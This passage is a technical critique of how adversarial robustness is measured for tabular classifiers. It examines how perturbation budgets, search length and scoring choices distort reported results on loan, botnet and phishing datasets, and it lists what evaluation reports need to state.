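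Simonetto and colleagues offer two explanations that may apply. One is that limits on feature values can conflict with relationships between features, which produces invalid records at large budgets. For example, suppose an attack raises a loan with a high interest rate to the largest amount in the training data. The formula for the monthly instalment may then give a figure above the highest instalment in the training data, so a record that follows the formula exceeds the instalment limit. Simonetto and colleagues count invalid records as correctly classified, which raises robust accuracy.

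Their other explanation is that MoEvA2 has to balance three aims and can discard a valid adversarial record while looking for a better one. They observed this when they ran the search for longer, not when they raised ε. On the loan data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when they increased the number of generations from 100 to 1,000. With a population ten times as large, the attack's success grew with every increase in generations, although the search took 3.4 times as long.

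CAPGD's step size may also contribute. The attack starts with a step of 2ε, which is 10 at the largest budget, although each scaled feature only ranges from 0 to 1. Even if the attack halves the step at every opportunity during its ten iterations, the last step is still at least 0.3. At ε = 0.5, the same schedule reduces the step to about 0.03. Large steps push many features to their limits and make it harder to find a combination of feature values that satisfies the constraints.

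An evaluator can correct such a curve without improving the attack by saving each successful record and counting it as a success at every larger budget. A rougher correction is to report, for each budget, the lowest result at that budget or any smaller one. This changes STG's result from 48.9% to 38.5%.

Comparing the search with simple copying would also help. Simonetto and colleagues point out in the 2021 framework that with a large enough ε, even a real record from the target class counts as adversarial. A budget of 5 is 73% of the largest possible distance between two loan records, so an evaluator could copy the changeable values from a loan that the network approves, recalculate the instalment and test the result. Many copies would fail because the lender's own columns stay fixed. But trying a few hundred real loans per applicant takes little compute, and a search that succeeds less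 often than copying is clearly too weak.

### Budget and search effort on the botnet data

The main text of *Constrained Adaptive Attack* says that ε has little effect on the attack. It shows results only for the botnet data, which Simonetto and colleagues chose because the only networks that remained robust in their earlier tests were trained on it. In the full results, given in an appendix, a larger ε lowers robust accuracy for 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network.

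The statement is too strong even for the botnet data, since VIME falls from 56.1% to 34.0% and TabTransformer from 95.3% to 86.5%. But search length matters far more for two of the networks. The next table compares the two effects.

| Network | ε from 0.25 to 5, with 100 generations | 50 generations, ε = 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.2 → 94.0 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
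| VIME | 56.1 → 34.0 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 86.5 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 → 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

When the attack runs for 100 generations, RLN's robust accuracy stays near 94% at every budget up to a maximum perturbation length (ε) of 5, but with 1,000 generations it falls to zero at ε = 0.5. The flat curve at 100 generations therefore reflects how little the search could do in that time, and isn't evidence that RLN resists the attack. Testing whether RLN is robust at smaller budgets would require repeating the sweep over ε with the longer search.

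TabTransformer's robust accuracy, by contrast, barely changes with ten times as many search generations but falls by almost nine points with a larger perturbation budget. Varying only the search effort would not have revealed this weakness.

The choice of attack can matter more than either setting. At ε = 0.5, TabNet kept 96.1% robust accuracy on the botnet data against CAPGD alone and 0.0% against CAA. In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignore the constraints while searching. On the phishing data, RLN kept 90.1% robust accuracy against such an attack and 10.8% against CAA. Both comparisons hold the network and budget fixed.

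### The same datasets at different budgets

Two studies that use the same data can report very different attack strengths. The 2021 framework and the 2024 study differ in both their budgets and the amount of search, so differences between their results cannot be attributed to ε alone.

| Setting or result | 2021 framework | *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 budget, loans | 0.2 | 0.5 |
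| L2 budget, botnet | 4 | 0.5 |
| C-PGD iterations | 1,000 | 10 |
| C-PGD on the loans | succeeds on 9.85% of records | leaves robust accuracy unchanged on all five networks |
| MoEvA2 generations, botnet | 1,000 | 100 |
| MoEvA2 on the botnet data | succeeds on 100% | robust accuracy from 0.0% to 95.3%, depending on the network |

On the botnet data, the attack weakened when ε fell from 4 to 0.5, but the shorter search explains at least part of that drop better than the smaller budget does. Simonetto and colleagues found in 2021 that budgets from 0.5 to 8 gave similar results, while the number of generations made a large difference. At ε = 4, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000.

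On the loans, C-PGD became weaker although its budget grew. The studies attacked different networks, so one can't isolate the cause, but the step schedule printed in the 2024 paper suggests one. With K iterations, the step at iteration k is

η = ε · 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 1,000 iterations, K/7 rounds down to 142, so the attack takes about 142 steps of each size before dividing the size by ten. With 10 iterations, K/7 rounds down to 1, and the step shrinks tenfold every time. If each step has a length of η, the gradient steps together can move a record no further than

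0.5 · (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …) ≈ 0.056

which is a ninth of the stated budget. C-PGD's poor showing against CAPGD may then come partly from this schedule, and a reader who saw only "ε = 0.5" would assume that both attacks could use all of it.

Reported attack strength also depends on the network. In 2021, MoEvA2 fooled a plain three-layer network on 97.48% of the loan records at a budget of 0.2. In 2024, at a larger budget of 0.5, it fooled STG on only about 17% of the loan records that STG had classified correctly. The two figures can't be plotted on one curve of attack strength against ε.

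### Training within a smaller budget

A result for an adversarially trained network involves two budgets, one for the records it trained on and one for the attack that tests it. In the 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues used a training budget of 0.05 and an attack budget of 0.2 on the loan data, and budgets of 1 and 4 on the botnet data. They describe this fourfold difference as an established standard for such evaluations.

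Attacking with a larger budget than the one used in training tests whether the protection extends to larger changes, but it also makes failures harder to interpret. After adversarial training on MoEvA2's records, the loan network still misclassified 85.2% of attacked records, down from 97.48%. Adversarial training may work badly on these data, or it may work up to the training budget of 0.05 but not up to the attack budget of 0.2. Attacking the same network at 0.05 would distinguish between these explanations.

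The mismatch alone doesn't explain the weak result. Attack success fell from 41.51% to 3.90% against a random forest trained on loan records altered within the same budget, and from 100% to 0.8% against the neural network for the botnet data. The number of training records also matters. With about three times as many altered records, MoEvA2's success against the loan network fell to 82%.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* uses a smaller ratio, with an attack budget 1.7 times the defence budget. The first version of *Constrained Adaptive Attack* used different norms for training and attack, as well as different sizes. Its training budget was an L-infinity distance of 4/255, which allows an L2 distance of at most 0.11 over the 47 loan columns, while its attack budget was an L2 distance of 0.5. If a paper says only that a network was adversarially trained, readers can't tell how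 far the test attack exceeded the training budget.

### *Tabular Bench* and networks that raise too many alarms

*Tabular Bench* extends the sweep to adversarially trained networks, with and without data augmentation (adding synthetic records to the training data). On the phishing data at ε = 5, Simonetto and colleagues report that TabNet's robust accuracy stays above 40% with adversarial training and augmentation together but falls to 0% with adversarial training alone.

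At the benchmark's usual budget of 0.5, the order is reversed. TabNet gets 91.8% with adversarial training alone and 89.9% with the best combination of adversarial training and augmentation. A reader who saw only these results would conclude that augmentation makes no useful difference.

However, the 91.8% makes the first network look better than it is. Before any attack, it detects 99.4% of phishing addresses, but 37.4% of its alarms are false. Half of the addresses in the dataset are legitimate, so it must flag about 59% of the legitimate ones. The best augmented TabNet flags about 20% of them.

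Robust accuracy doesn't penalise false alarms because the benchmark attacks only phishing addresses. A network that classified every address as phishing would score 100% at any budget. On the loan data, one TabNet has a robust accuracy of 100% because it predicts default for everyone, which makes its ordinary accuracy 20.1%.

The same problem affects the public leaderboard. In a screenshot from June 2024, it ranks the STG networks for botnet detection by robust accuracy. The top network scores 98.3%, but only about 1 in 80 of its alarms is correct. A network with standard training ranks lower, at 95.3%, although 98% of its alarms are correct. The leaderboard lists precision, but precision doesn't affect the ranking.

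The result at ε = 5 may also overstate the augmented network's robustness. Two records with 63 scaled features can be at most 7.9 apart, so a budget of 5 should let the attack turn many phishing records into close copies of legitimate ones. The augmented network accepts about 80% of legitimate addresses, so it should accept many of these copies too. Unless fixed features or constraints block most of them, the network's robust accuracy of over 40% may partly reflect the same search failures that occur on the loans. The result is good evidence that the attack has more difficulty with the augmented network, but weaker evidence that few adversarial records exist.

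These sweeps change the size of the L2 region but not its shape. Simonetto and colleagues provide code for L2 and L-infinity distances and explain what another distance would require. MoEvA2 needs only a function that computes the distance, and that function doesn't need a gradient. CAPGD also needs a projection that returns a record to the permitted region. To set the budget in dollars, someone could supply a price list and a projection for a weighted L1 norm and rerun the benchmark on the same networks.

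### Choosing ε where success levels off

*TabAttackBench* sets the budget ε at the point where the attacks' success rates stop rising. This is 0.3 for FGSM, PGD and BIM (a repeated FGSM without PGD's random start), and 1 for C&W and DeepFool.

This rule gives each attack a large enough budget that a poor result is less likely to come from the budget being too tight. It also avoids budgets so large that they add distance without adding successes. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to compare different algorithms at full strength.

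But an ε chosen this way reflects the attack algorithm more than the attacker's abilities. The 2021 framework used the same rule for the loans, and C-PGD levelled off at 0.1 and MoEvA2 at 0.2 on the same network, although an applicant's ability to falsify an income doesn't depend on the algorithm. The levelling-off point also depends on the network. In the 2024 sweep, STG's robust accuracy on the loans was still falling between 0.5 and 1, far beyond the 0.2 that seemed sufficient for the earlier network.

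The rule can make the test harder for a defended network. If adversarial training moves the levelling-off point from 0.3 to 0.6, the evaluator would attack the defended network with twice the budget. A flat stretch can also occur because the search has stopped working, as happened for RLN on the botnet data.

*TabAttackBench*'s budgets also make it harder to compare L-infinity attacks (FGSM, BIM and PGD) with L2 attacks (C&W and DeepFool). On tables with more than 11 columns, each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't, and only the L2 budget is large enough to flip a yes/no flag.

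The norm, the budget and the algorithm therefore all contribute to any difference between the two groups in attack success, or in how noticeable the changes are, as in the tests by He and colleagues. Running PGD under both norms would remove the difference in algorithms. The evaluator could then match the budgets on a measure that doesn't depend on the attacks, such as the largest income change each budget permits.

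### Budgets in evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations have not settled on one budget.

| Evaluation | Budget | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
| *CaFA* (2025) | L-infinity, 1/30 for ordered features; no bound on categories | each feature's range |
| *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) | L2, 0.4 | one radius for five datasets, whose average records are 2.25 to 4.88 long |
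| *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) | L2, 0.5 for the attack and 0.3 for the defence | the scaled features of each table |
| *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks* (2025) | 0.5 for PGD | half of each range by one description, standard deviations by another |
| *TabAttackBench* (2025) | L-infinity, 0.3; L2, 1 | the scaled features of each table |
| *AURORA* (2026) | no hard cut-off; successes lose weight beyond a threshold | a threshold computed from each dataset |

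A budget of 0.5 allows much larger changes under the L∞ norm than under the L2 norm. If every feature is scaled to [0, 1], an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attack move all the features by half their range at once, whereas an L2 budget of 0.5 lets it move only one that far. Moving 28 features by half their range produces a change with an L2 length of 2.6, more than five times the L2 budget.

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables. They take labelled records from a new table as part of their input and make predictions without further training. If an evaluator computes the ranges used for scaling from those records, choosing different records changes the budget in dollars as well as the model's predictions. The evaluator should fix the ranges first and use them for every set of records.

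### What a report must state

To compare two robustness results, a reader must work out which changes each attack could make and how thoroughly it searched among them. The table lists what a report on the invented loan model would need to include.

| Item | Entry for the invented loan model |
|---|---|
| Scaler | min-max scaling with training ranges: income 0 to 1,000,000 dollars, accounts 0 to 40 |
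| Encoding in the distance | loan term as 0 or 1; home ownership as four one-hot columns |
| Changeable features | income, accounts, loan term and home ownership |
| Bound in raw units | at L2 0.5, one feature alone: 500,000 dollars or 20 accounts; term and home ownership fixed |
| Curve over ε | robust accuracy at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 |
| Search effort | attack, step size, iterations, random starts and generations, with a second run at ten times the effort |
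| Scoring | treatment of invalid records and of original errors; share of good applicants rejected |

The entry in raw units is the easiest to add and probably the most useful to someone outside the field. A lender can judge whether a false income of 550,000 dollars is plausible on an application, but cannot judge an L2 distance of 0.5. The entry would also reveal a typing error that made the income range ten times too wide.

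The curve should include the budgets at which new kinds of change become possible. With this encoding, those budgets are 1 for the loan term and 1.41 for home ownership.

An evaluator can look for the shortest successful change to each record and build the robust accuracy curve from those distances, instead of running a separate attack at each budget. Suppose the attack succeeds on four of five records, and the shortest changes found are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0.2, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. A curve built this way never rises as the budget grows, and readers can check it at whichever budget they consider realistic.

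The curve can also be used to compare networks by the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. Linear interpolation between the published points for the intensive-care data puts this budget at about 0.15 for TabNet, 0.44 for TabTransformer, 0.51 for VIME, 0.78 for RLN and 1.0 for STG. This comparison avoids an arbitrary choice between budgets of 0.5 and 1, but it still depends on the scaling and the strength of the search.

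Search effort is the hardest item to report well, because an evaluator can't easily tell when an attack has done all it can. A common check is to double the effort and see whether the result changes, but this can suggest convergence too early. On the botnet data, doubling the generations from 50 to 100 lowered RLN's robust accuracy only from 95.8% to 94.0%, but doubling them again lowered it to 24.1%. A tenfold increase is a safer check, and running it on a few hundred records at one or two budgets keeps the computation manageable.
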